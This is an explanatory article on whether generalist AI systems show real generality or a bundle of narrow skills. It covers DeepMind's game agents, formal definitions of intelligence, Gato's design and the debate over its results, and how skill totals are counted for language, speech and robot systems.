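# From single-task AI to systems with many skills: is it generality or a collection of narrow competences?

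## From one system per task to one system for many

A generalist model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that uses a single set of learned numbers for many kinds of work. The same network may caption a photograph, hold a conversation and move a robot arm. For most of the field's history, engineers instead built a separate program for each task, such as playing chess or telling cats from dogs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played only chess. Generalist models now have hundreds or thousands of skills, and researchers disagree about whether the growing number is a move toward generality, the ability to do, or quickly learn, tasks in many domains outside the system's training. The models may instead have a collection of narrow competences, each of which works only near its own training data and does little to improve the others.

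A task is a specified job with a way to score it, such as one Atari game or one sentence to translate. A skill is an ability, such as grasping or translating, that serves a range of similar tasks. Translating French to English and English to French can count as one skill or two, so any total depends on how finely we choose to divide skills.

Most of these systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The weights are the learned numbers in those calculations, and they determine how the network behaves. Training adjusts the weights gradually so that the outputs score better, either against examples of correct answers or, in reinforcement learning, by the reward that the network's actions receive. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Transfer is the effect that training on one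 task has on performance in another. It is positive if the training helps, as learning Spanish helps a student of Portuguese, and negative if it harms.

### One algorithm, one architecture, one set of weights

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), from the London AI laboratory DeepMind, described a network that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, from the screen image. The network received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated how many points would follow each possible move. At first the program moved at random, and later it mostly chose the move with the highest estimate. It stored its experience and trained on it in random order. For each stored move, it compared its estimate with the points earned plus the estimate for the next screen, then adjusted the network's weights to reduce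 the difference. The team gave it no hints about individual games. The method beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games tested, and an expert human player on three.

The researchers trained a new network for each game, so the result was seven separate players. They kept the learning procedure, the settings and the layout of the network the same, apart from the number of possible moves at the output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a follow-up on the same console, states the goal that one algorithm with fixed settings should learn each game separately. Training took about a week on one graphics processor per game. A network trained for one game could not play another well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

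DeepMind's work on board games followed the same pattern. AlphaGo, which beat a human champion at Go in 2016, led to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go purely by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues then removed the parts that depended on Go, such as the use of the board's symmetry, to make AlphaZero (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. A search procedure uses both to look ahead and choose a move. After each game against itself, training adjusts the weights to bring the forecast closer to the actual result and the probabilities closer to what the search chose. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero lost none to Stockfish, a champion chess program, and eight to Elmo, its counterpart in shogi (Japanese chess). The settings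 were nearly identical across chess, shogi and Go, but the team trained "a separate instance" for each game, each with its own weights. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which added a learned model of how each game unfolds and extended the method to Atari games while still playing the three board games.

"One system" can mean one algorithm, one architecture or one set of weights. The algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the weights. The architecture is the network's layers and how they connect. The weights are the result of training and hold whatever the network has learned. DeepMind's game programs reused the algorithm and most of the architecture but learned new weights for each game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of game-playing systems, makes the same distinction. Its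 examples include DreamerV3, a later algorithm that handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration but learned a separate model for each.

Reusing an algorithm to train separate networks shows that the learning procedure is general, which is an achievement, but what one network learns about Go cannot help or harm another. Sharing weights across games makes such transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it. Luo and colleagues point out that success on an unseen game is a further test.

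Language models brought shared weights into ordinary use. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Translation, summarising and question answering all take text as input and produce text as output, so one network can do them all. By about 2020 researchers could move such a model from one task to another by changing only the text they fed it, for instance by putting a few worked examples before the request. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) extended this approach to action. They turned images, button presses and robot movements into tokens and trained one network, Gato, on 604 tasks.

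### Two definitions of intelligence

Whether a system that can do more tasks is more general depends partly on what one measures. Much of the argument draws on two formal definitions.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions, so a game of chess is one and a maze is another. Their formula is

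$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbol π stands for the agent and μ for one environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that prefer simple explanations, following Occam's razor.

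They applied the formula to Deep Blue and concluded that its universal intelligence is very low. Chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward in any other. A crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A practical test has to use a finite sample of environments.

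Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from a different complaint. Skill at a task says little about intelligence, he argues, because a developer can buy it, either by writing knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. His example is a table that stores situations from a video game with a good action for each and answers any new situation with the action for its nearest neighbour. With enough entries it can master any game for which a developer can generate unlimited data, and it will still be useless at the next one. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. With words in place of some of his symbols, the formula is

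$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\, \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

The average runs over the tasks T within a chosen scope. For each task, θ is the level of skill required and ω is the value placed on reaching it. C is a possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and Pr(C) is its probability. Priors are the share of a solution already in the system before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution found in neither the starting system nor the simplest program that fits the training situations. Chollet measures these last three quantities by the lengths of computer programs, so his formula too needs an approximation before anyone can use it.

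He also distinguishes degrees of generalization:

- None: a noughts-and-crosses program that runs through every position meets nothing new.
- Local generalization, or robustness: the system handles new cases of a known task, as when a classifier sorts unfamiliar photographs of cats and dogs.
- Broad generalization, or flexibility: the system copes with a whole category of related tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee. Walking into a strange kitchen and making coffee is the standard example.
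- Extreme generalization: the system takes on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met.

Chollet reserves "generality" for extreme generalization across the range of things people do. He adds that a test task should be new to the developers as well as to the system, since a developer who knows the task can build in the answer. In 2019, he placed the deep learning of the time at the level of local generalization.

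Deep Blue scores low under both definitions. Legg and Hutter's formula gives it little credit because it fails outside chess, and Chollet's because its programmers supplied its chess knowledge. AlphaZero shows the difference between the definitions more clearly. Its finished chess network, with the weights frozen, scores low under Legg and Hutter's formula for the same reason as Deep Blue. Chollet's definition rates the training procedure instead, because the finished network is only a "skill program", the product of an intelligent process. That procedure learned three games, which counts in its favour, but it used 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions for each, or about 2.9 billion positions counting repeats, which lowers its score because Chollet's formula divides by experience.

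Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's can rate a model differently if it starts with a great deal of knowledge, even when everyone agrees on its test scores. Suppose a network has absorbed most of the public web and does well in a thousand environments at the first attempt. Legg and Hutter's definition has no term for what an agent knew beforehand or how much data it consumed, so every reward counts in full and the network can rate high. Chollet's definition divides by that knowledge and gives credit only for what went beyond it, so the same network may rate only modestly.

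Both definitions can be abused. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define human-level AI, warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially. Chollet's approach risks being too narrow, since it may come to measure only aptitude for the kind of abstract puzzle used in the ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of his paper. Results on those tests do support his point that equal scores can hide unequal efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems of similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, though it compared the cost of running the systems rather than the experience in Chollet's formula.

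### The two hypotheses and what they predict

Generality and a collection of narrow competences are best understood as two ends of a scale. Few people would put any real system exactly at either end, and the human mind also falls between them. Chollet rejects both the old view that the mind is a bundle of special-purpose programs and the opposing view that it is a blank slate that can learn anything. People learn far more than evolution prepared them for, but they are poor at whole classes of problems, such as finding their way in four dimensions.

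A system's position on the scale should show up in several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Toward generality | Toward a collection of narrow competences |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Training on one task helps others, including distant ones | Help stops at close relatives, and unrelated tasks may harm each other |
| Held-out tasks (tasks kept out of training) | Performance declines gradually as tasks grow less familiar | Performance collapses a short way from the training data |
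| Speed of learning | Each new task needs fewer examples than the last | A new task costs about as much as the first one did |
| Scores across many models | A model that is good at one thing tends to be good at the rest | Scores on unrelated tasks vary independently |
| Network internals | The same parts do the work for many different tasks | Each task has its own parts |

Of these signs, success on held-out tasks is the most direct evidence of generality, if the tasks are really new. Correlated scores are weaker evidence, which Chollet illustrates with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so a battery of sports tests would yield a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. Yet human bodies are unfit for almost every environment in the universe. Shared internals also need careful interpretation, since two tasks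 may share only the machinery for reading an image.

### A switch with 600 specialists

The number of skills a system has cannot settle whether it is general or a collection of narrow competences. An engineer could train 600 separate networks, one for each of 600 tasks, and add a switch that sends each request to the right one, such as a chess position to the chess network or a French sentence to the French translator. To a user, this would look like one system with 600 skills, and on a test of those 600 tasks it would do as well as the best specialist systems available. The engineer could even store all 600 networks in one file and accurately describe the contents as a single set of weights.

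The system fails the other tests. Nothing transfers between its networks, so deleting 599 of them leaves the last one playing exactly as before. Given a held-out task, say draughts, the switch has no suitable network to choose, and if it picks the chess network, the moves will be nonsense. Adding draughts means training a 601st network from scratch, with as much data as it would have needed without the other 600. The file contains 600 blocks of numbers with no connections between them.

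Correlated scores are the only test the switch might pass by accident. If several engineers built such switches, each specialist's score would depend on its own data, so a switch's skill at chess would not predict its skill at French. But an engineer with a large budget could improve all 600 specialists at once. Scores would then be correlated across builders with different budgets, even though the specialists shared no ability.

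The switch scores close to zero on Chollet's formula because it contains every solution before the test begins and has nothing left to generalize. Legg and Hutter's formula scores it like 600 Deep Blues combined, with a small contribution from each of 600 fairly complex environments and almost nothing from the simple ones, which the formula weights most heavily. A practical benchmark that averaged results over the same 600 tasks would give it full marks.

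A small design change moves the system along the scale. Suppose the engineer rebuilds the 200 image-based specialists to share one object-recognition network trained on all their data. A new visual task then needs fewer examples, and training on parcel sorting may improve cup grasping, but the French translator does not benefit.

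## Gato: one network trained on 604 tasks

Gato, which DeepMind announced on 12 May 2022, was trained on 604 tasks and from the outside looks much like the imaginary switch with 600 specialists. It plays Atari games, captions photographs, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm. A journalist soon compared it to a games console. Two days after the announcement, Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind who had worked on Gato, wrote on Twitter that the rest of the way to human-level AI was a matter of scale.

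Gato is small and old by present standards, but it remains a useful case because Reed and colleagues kept the design simple, listed the tasks, and held four of them out of training to see how quickly the network could learn them.

### Words, pictures and movements as one sequence

Gato is a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. A transformer can work on any data that engineers can write out as a sequence of tokens, so much of Gato's design lies in the conversion:

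- Text becomes word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- An image becomes a series of squares, each 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order from the top left. A small image-processing network turns each square into a list of numbers of the same length as the list that stands for a word piece.
- Button presses become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Those numbers also stand for word pieces, so the network has to use a token's place in the sequence to tell a joystick move from a syllable.
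- Joint angles, forces and other continuous values fall into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

For example, a joint value of 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1 lies 1.25 above the bottom of a range 2 units long, or 0.625 of the way up. Multiplying 0.625 by 1,024 gives 640, so the value falls in bin 640, and adding 32,000 makes it token 32,640. When Gato moves an arm, it reverses these steps to turn the token back into a joint value. Each bin is about 0.002 wide, so 0.250 and 0.251 become the same token. If an arm needs five numbers at every moment, the network produces five tokens one after another, and each depends on those before it.

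A recorded game then becomes a long line of tokens: a screen, a separator, a move, the next screen, and so on. An Atari screen makes 20 squares, so one step of play, including the separator and the move, takes 22 tokens. The network can process 1,024 tokens at a time, or about 46 steps.

Gato learns as language models do, by predicting the next token, with one change. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how poor the predictions were. For one sequence the loss is

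$$L = -\sum_{l} m_l \,\log p(s_l \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{l-1})$$

Here s_l is the token at position l, and p is the probability the network assigned to it given all earlier tokens. A recorded move adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability was only 0.01. The change is the mask m, which equals 1 when the token is text or an action and 0 otherwise.

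Because of the mask, only one of the 22 tokens in an Atari step contributes to the loss, the one for the button. Gato is not trained to predict the next screen, and the loss does not directly reward predicting where a move will lead. Unlike MuZero, Gato has no search procedure. It outputs the move it predicts is most likely to come next in a recording of this kind.

The main version of Gato has 1.18 billion weights. That was small even in 2022, when the language model GPT-3 had 175 billion. The team kept Gato small so it could respond fast enough to control a real robot arm.

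The sequence contains no task label, and two tasks may start from the same view of the same room, so the designers used prompts to indicate the task. They began a quarter of the training sequences with an excerpt from another recording of the same agent doing the same task. Half of these excerpts came from the end of a recording, so they showed the finished job. At test time, the researchers also began with a successful demonstration, then let Gato alternate between observing and acting. Gato therefore achieved its scores on control tasks after being shown part of the task done correctly.

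### What the 604 tasks were

The 604 tasks consist of 596 control tasks, in which the network acts in a game, a simulator or the physical world, and 8 datasets of text and images.

| Group | Tasks | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| DM Lab | 254 | Moves through 3D rooms and mazes in first-person view |
| DM Control Suite, four versions | 110 | Moves simulated bodies, for example to balance a pole or walk |
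| Atari | 79 | Plays console games from the screen |
| BabyAI | 46 | Follows written instructions in a grid of rooms |
| Meta-World | 45 | Handles objects with a simulated robot arm |
| Modular RL | 38 | Makes simulated walkers with various limbs move forward |
| Procgen | 16 | Plays arcade-style games with randomly generated levels |
| Other control tasks | 8 | Stacks blocks in simulation and with a real arm, solves Sokoban puzzles and follows instructions in a virtual playroom, among others |
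| Vision and language datasets | 8 | Continues text, captions images and answers questions about them |

DM Lab and the Control Suite together supply 60% of the tasks. The Control Suite's four versions largely repeat the same bodies and goals. One gives the network joint readings, another gives it camera images, and in the other two the designers varied physical properties such as friction by small or large amounts. A stricter count could reduce the suite's 110 tasks to about 30. But it would have to raise the figure for language, because a huge body of web pages, books, news and computer code counts as a single task. Everything Gato does with the real robot arm also counts as one task.

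Almost all the control data came from other programs. DeepMind recorded the actions of specialist agents that had learned by trial and error, then trained Gato to predict those actions, a method called behavioural cloning. The method worked better when the team kept only recordings that earned at least 80% of the agent's usual reward. For DM Lab, a single agent trained on 18 families of levels produced the recordings for all 254 tasks.

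Gato therefore learned to imitate skills that other networks had already found. *Gato's Generalisation*, a critique from May 2022 written as devil's advocate, calls this distillation, which means copying what several networks have learned into another. It notes that many of these specialist networks needed more than 100 million steps of experience each. Chollet's definition divides by experience, so a fair account would have to count that experience for Gato as well.

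The same critique compares Gato with the Atari network of Mnih and colleagues, which learned without demonstrations and used about a million weights per game. Gato is roughly a thousand times larger. The comparison is a little harsh, since Gato's weights also serve several hundred other tasks. But 1.18 billion weights across 604 tasks is still almost 2 million per task, more than the first Atari network used for a whole game, so Gato could in principle have stored most of its control skills separately.

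### Scores on the training tasks

Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where 0% is the score of an agent that acts at random and 100% is the score of the specialist program Gato was trained to copy. When they write "expert", they mean that program, not a human expert. Gato passed 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. That is a remarkable range for one small network, but 50% is a low threshold, only halfway between random behaviour and the specialist.

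On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 games and more than doubled it in 11 of them. The team also trained a network of the same size on Atari recordings alone, and it beat the average human in 44 of 51 games. In the other seven, the specialist agents that made the recordings had also scored below the human average. The Atari-only network therefore did about as well as an imitator could, while Gato, which had hundreds of other tasks to learn, reached the human average on 21 fewer games.

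The paper takes the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. *Gato's Generalisation* cites that remark as an example of motivated reasoning in the presentation of results. Either reading fits the results, because the Atari-only network had more weights available for Atari and was trained only on Atari, which made up about a fifth of Gato's training. The comparison does rule out that, at this size, training on the other 500 or so tasks improved Atari performance enough to make up for the network capacity they used.

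On a real robot, Gato did about as well as a specialist network. The benchmark task was to stack a red object on a blue one and ignore a green one. On five sets of shapes missing from the training data, Gato succeeded about 50% of the time, against 49% for an earlier network built for this benchmark. Handling new shapes in a familiar task is local generalization in Chollet's terms.

Language was Gato's weakest area. The paper gives sample conversations instead of benchmark scores and acknowledges that the replies are often superficial or wrong. Gato named Paris as the capital of France in one sample and Marseille in another. In the paper's opening illustration, it responds to a request for a poem with "I don't know exactly what to write," although news coverage credited it with writing poetry.

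### Four held-out tasks and a new stacking order

None of those scores distinguishes Gato from the switch, so the held-out tasks matter more. For these, the researchers fine-tuned the network on recordings of the new task and observed how fast it improved. Ideally they would have prompted Gato with a few demonstrations instead, as people do with language models, but each demonstration takes up so many tokens that the 1,024-token limit left too little room. Fine-tuning tests how fast Gato learns, but it doesn't show what Gato could do zero-shot, with no examples.

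These experiments used a smaller Gato with 364 million weights. They held out one task each from the Control Suite, Meta-World, DM Lab and Atari, and compared four starting points: a network pretrained on everything except the held-out task, one pretrained only on other tasks from the same group, one pretrained only on text and images, and one with random weights.

- Swinging up a pole on a cart (Control Suite): pretraining on everything worked best, and pretraining on the same group came second. Text and images gave no benefit.
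- Assembly with a simulated arm (Meta-World): the order was the same at the top, with a smaller gap. Text and images made learning worse than starting from scratch.
- Collecting apples in a 3D world (DM Lab): pretraining on other DM Lab tasks was enough to approach the maximum score, so the rest of the data had nothing to add. Text and images alone also helped.
- Boxing (Atari): the network that started from scratch beat every pretrained version.

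The boxing result fits least well with the view that Gato is a step toward generality. Gato's training data included 79 other Atari games with the same kind of screen and the same controls, but they did not help it learn boxing. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looks too different from everything else in the data. Earlier researchers had also found that Atari games tend to interfere with each other when one network learns several.

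*Gato's Generalisation* sums up the pattern as fast learning after closely related pretraining, slow learning without it, and harm from distracting material. That is close to what a collection of narrow competences would produce, but two results fit this view less well. On the pole and assembly tasks, adding data from all the other groups beat pretraining on the same group alone, so something useful transferred between groups. Pretraining on photographs and text also helped with DM Lab, a 3D game, despite the wide difference between them. Reed and colleagues attribute this to DM Lab's fairly natural-looking images, which would mean that the transfer involved vision and not anything like planning. *Gato's Generalisation* agrees, and proposes removing all image data from pretraining to see whether the benefit disappears.

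Four tasks are weak evidence in any case. Each came from a group that Gato had otherwise trained on heavily, so none was a wholly new kind of task. The scoring was also generous, because each network's final score was the highest point of its smoothed scores during fine-tuning, which rewards lucky peaks.

Gato had been trained to stack a red object on a blue one with a robot arm, and the team then wanted it to stack blue on green. A person guided the arm through 500 demonstrations of the new task. After fine-tuning on them, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded in 0.5%. That network usually moved the arm toward the blue object and sometimes lifted it, but almost never finished a stable stack.

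A gap that wide clearly shows that Gato reused what it had learned. But the two tasks are very similar, with the same arm, the same kinds of object and the same sequence of reaching, gripping and placing. The comparison also doesn't show whether the other 603 tasks contributed. A specialist trained only to stack red on blue would have been harder to beat than an untrained network, since it too would already have learned to grip and place.

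### "The Game is Over!"

The argument over Gato began the day after its release, when an opinion piece on the technology site The Next Web (2022) called it "a bunch of pre-trained, narrow models bundled neatly" and compared it to a console that stores 600 games rather than one game that can be played in 600 ways. This is wrong about how DeepMind built Gato. Narrow models supplied recordings for its training, but none of them is part of the finished network. The piece's test of general intelligence, whether a system can learn new tasks without prior training on them, is close to the one that matters here, and there was little evidence that Gato could pass it.

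De Freitas answered on 14 May in a thread that The Next Web reprinted in full: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He wrote that the remaining work was to make the models bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and innovative data. He said solving these problems would deliver artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with at least the range and resourcefulness of human intelligence. He added that this did not require philosophy about symbols, because large networks have no trouble creating and manipulating them.

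He had some evidence, since DeepMind had trained Gato in three sizes and the largest clearly performed best. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* explains his confidence by analogy with language models, which had improved, sometimes in leaps, as they grew to hundreds of times Gato's size. If Gato improved in the same way, a much larger version might be far better at everything. But the comparison mainly showed that larger versions did better on tasks in the training data. Reaching AGI this way would also require transfer to unfamiliar tasks to improve along with those scores, and the smaller Gato's failure at boxing did not support that assumption.

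The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, named the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", while granting that de Freitas knew size alone was not enough. His main evidence against it was a set of elementary mistakes. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could depict an astronaut on a horse but had trouble with "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Marcus saw the same mixture of brilliance and incomprehension in Gato. Critics had pointed out such errors in 1988, he argued, and enormous growth in data and network size had not eliminated them. He therefore considered it folly to infer from success on some problems that the same strategy would solve the rest. He also quoted Murray Shanahan of DeepMind, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalization.

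Most of Marcus's examples came from other systems, and they concern reliability more than range. Like many people, a system can be general but unreliable. His point about cubes is still relevant to generality, because it describes a failure of compositional generalization. The program could draw cubes and use both colours, but could not reliably combine them in the requested arrangement.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, joined in on 17 May. He rejected the idea of AGI because even humans are specialized, and preferred the term human-level AI. He considered scaling necessary but not sufficient. He argued that machines would also have to learn how the world works by observing it, as babies do, predict the effects of their own actions, and break complex tasks into smaller ones, and that nobody yet knew how to achieve this. The criticism fits Gato's design closely, because its loss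 masks out the tokens from which it could have learned to predict what happens next.

Another reply, O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks*, called Gato at best a false summit, a point that looks like the top of a mountain until a climber reaches it.

*Gato's Generalisation* makes the most specific case against Gato, judging it no more general than the collection of experts behind it. The paper suggests a mechanism, which it labels as speculation. Atari screens, joint readings and sentences look so different as tokens that the network can identify the domain almost at once. It may then process each domain along a largely separate path and memorise the right responses. Gato would then be a version of the switch, formed during training, with the early processing of images as its main shared part. The paper describes ways to check this, such as measuring how few of the network's layers are needed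 to identify the task, or looking for directions in its internal activity that act as task labels. It also says that meaningful success on tasks well outside the training distribution would overturn its judgement.

Later in 2022 Marcus described three ways scaling might fail. There might not be enough data, there might not be enough computing power, or some important abilities might not improve with scale. On computing power, he cited a draft estimate that scaling up to meet BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, would take more than a quarter of the electricity the United States used that year. His example of an ability that might not improve came from a test by Laura Ruis and colleagues of whether a model understands that answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" means no. The best model got 80.6% of the items right, and for most models extra size made little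 difference.

### Which predictions later work has tested

Marcus's concrete examples no longer hold. Current image generators can draw a red cube on a blue one. In the final version of their study, published in 2023, Ruis and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched the average human on the gloves test when prompted to reason step by step. By early 2025, leading models had nearly perfect scores on many tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of tasks that had been especially difficult for earlier models. Reaching those scores took less than a quarter of the American electricity supply.

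These results are evidence against the claim that such errors would persist as long as the basic method stayed the same. They give weaker support to the claim that only scale remained. Ruis and colleagues found that the type of fine-tuning greatly affected whether a model could handle the gloves test. The systems that followed GPT-4 were larger, but their makers also added new methods, including reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. De Freitas had listed "smarter memory" and "INNOVATIVE DATA", terms so broad that it is hard to name an advance that would have proved him wrong.

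Nobody has run the direct test, which would be to train a Gato a hundred or a thousand times larger on correspondingly more tasks. DeepMind's RoboCat of 2023 reused Gato's design only for robot arms. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) describes a similar open system, with one transformer for games, simulated bodies, text and images. Its developers restored part of what Gato's mask had removed by training the network to predict observations as well as actions. This helped somewhat when the observation term had a small weight in the loss and hurt when the weight was large. The result mildly supports LeCun's view that prediction matters, though predicting observations falls far short of the planning he had in mind.

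In line with the request for more held-out tasks, later game agents and robot models have been tested on many more than Gato's four. The guess about separate paths inside Gato remains untested in Gato itself. DeepMind never released the weights, so outside researchers can't look for the task labels and have had to use other networks for the layer-by-layer experiments that the critique proposed in 2022.

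## How many skills current systems have, and how skills are counted

A claim that a system has a thousand skills can mean that its developers trained it on a thousand tasks, that they tested it on a thousand, or that it did a thousand well enough to meet some standard. These counts often differ widely. Gato, for instance, reached 50% of the expert score on about 450 of its 604 training tasks. Newer systems have longer task lists, but most published totals still count the tasks used in training or testing.

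### Text tasks

Very long lists of tasks first appeared in language research. BIG-bench, a test collection that about 450 researchers assembled in 2022, has 204 tasks, from finding a checkmate to guessing a film from a row of emoji. Super-NaturalInstructions, from the same year, has 1,616 tasks, each with written instructions. The FLAN collection, which Google researchers used to fine-tune language models to follow instructions, has 1,836.

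Adding these totals would count some tasks twice, because 1,554 of FLAN's tasks came from Super-NaturalInstructions. The collections also had different purposes. BIG-bench is a test, and a model can attempt all 204 tasks and fail most of them. FLAN is training material, so its total is the number of tasks a model trained on it has practised. Super-NaturalInstructions served both purposes, with 119 of its English tasks held out for testing.

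Super-NaturalInstructions groups its 1,616 tasks into 76 types, an average of about 21 per type. Two neighbouring tasks may use the same passages, with one requiring the system to write a question about a passage and the other requiring it to give the answer. By contrast, Gato's list of training data has a single entry for its huge body of text.

More recent suites have not made the lists much longer. MEGA-Bench (2025) has 505 tasks that combine text with images, and SuperGPQA (2025) has exam questions from 285 graduate disciplines. Other test designers focused on difficulty. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025) replaces each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, which had become too easy for leading models, with a harder task that requires a similar ability. A model that passes the new version can do much more than one that passes only the old version, but both would be counted as having passed 23 tasks.

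The number of text tasks counted for a current chatbot mostly reflects how many tests people have written. Its users also make up requests that no test covers.

### Languages

Languages are easier to count than text tasks, although linguists disagree about where a dialect ends and a language begins. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest speech system with published results, a family of networks from Meta. The networks transcribe more than 1,600 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, including over 500 that no earlier speech recognition system had handled. Meta's previous system, MMS, handles about 1,100, and OpenAI's widely used Whisper handles 99. Translation systems have generally covered fewer languages. Meta's No Language Left Behind handled 200 in 2022, and Google Translate reached 243 in June 2024.

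Omnilingual ASR learns in two stages. First, one part of the network finds patterns in 4.3 million hours of untranscribed recordings. The team then adds a second part, built like a language model, and trains the whole network on transcribed recordings to turn those patterns into text. The score is the character error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra characters for every 100 in the correct transcript. Keren and colleagues chose 10 as their standard, which they acknowledge is very coarse. At that rate, many words in a sentence may contain a mistake.

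The largest version met the standard in 1,237 of 1,570 languages, or nearly four in five. A second breakdown, which includes some languages missing from the first, shows where it fell short.

| Transcribed speech available for training | Languages | Languages that met the standard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 | 95% |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 | 36% |

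Languages with 10 to 50 hours of transcribed speech did as well on this measure as those with more, so quality fell mainly below ten hours. The average error rate was 3.1 in the group with the most data and 18.0 in the group with the least. All 35 languages of the Caucasus and 82 of 83 from the Amazon basin met the standard, compared with only 61 of 92 in the Afroasiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

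Some of these passes may have been easy, because much of the coverage comes from the dataset behind MMS, which consists mainly of religious recordings. The same network had an average error rate of 1.0 on 66 languages from that dataset and 5.6 on 81 languages from FLEURS, a more varied test. The comparison is rough because the two sets of languages differ, but a network that can transcribe scripture readings may do worse on phone calls in the same language.

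Whisper's count of 99 languages calls for the same caution. Its largest version got more than one character in five wrong on average across the 81 of those languages in FLEURS. But on a test of eight languages with plenty of data, it slightly outperformed the largest Omnilingual network, with an error rate of 2.0 against 2.4, even though Omnilingual covers sixteen times as many languages.

Totals like these also don't show how much of a model the languages share. For one test, Meta's team gave MMS a small block of extra weights, called an adapter, for each language and trained each block separately. MMS was then partly a shared network and partly a set of language-specific parts. Omnilingual ASR drops the adapters.

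Another experiment by Keren and colleagues is better evidence about generality than the total of 1,600. They removed 32 languages from training. Then, without changing the network's weights, they gave it ten short recordings with transcripts in one of the missing languages, followed by the recording it had to transcribe. The error rate averaged 14.4, against 26.3 for the best network that received no examples. The team calls this zero-shot, although the term usually means that no examples are given. Ten examples are very few, so the network clearly used something it had learned from other languages, but the result still did not meet the team's own standard.

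The version that learns from examples also got worse at a large group of languages it had trained on, where its error rate rose from 2.9 to 4.3. No single Omnilingual network is best for both known and new languages, so Meta released separate ones.

### Games and robots

The largest totals for games and robots count training material. NitroGen, a game-playing network, learned from videos of more than 1,000 games. In Luo and colleagues' Game2Player project, one AI system adapted web games into 568 practice environments with 3,436 tasks in total. Open X-Embodiment pools robot recordings from many laboratories, which its compilers divide into 527 skills or, more finely, 160,266 tasks.

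Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November 2026, shows how a report can overstate what a count of tested tasks means. This vision-language-action model takes in camera images and instructions and puts out movements. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. It also tested a humanoid robot on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, where the robot picked metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays with a 96% success rate. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) opens by saying that robots can learn more than 200 new tasks and carry them out in real factories with 96% success, but its later account of the factory test shows that the 96% applies only to the bracket task.

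For the other tasks, Google reported success rates between 30% and 100% higher than before, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, so a 100% gain could mean a rise from 45% to 90% or from 10% to 20%. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported a few individual results in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Success at closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0% to 93%, at taking down a hanging cup from 29% to 75%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. All three count as tasks attempted, but whether sweeping counts as a skill at a 52% success rate depends on how a skill is defined.

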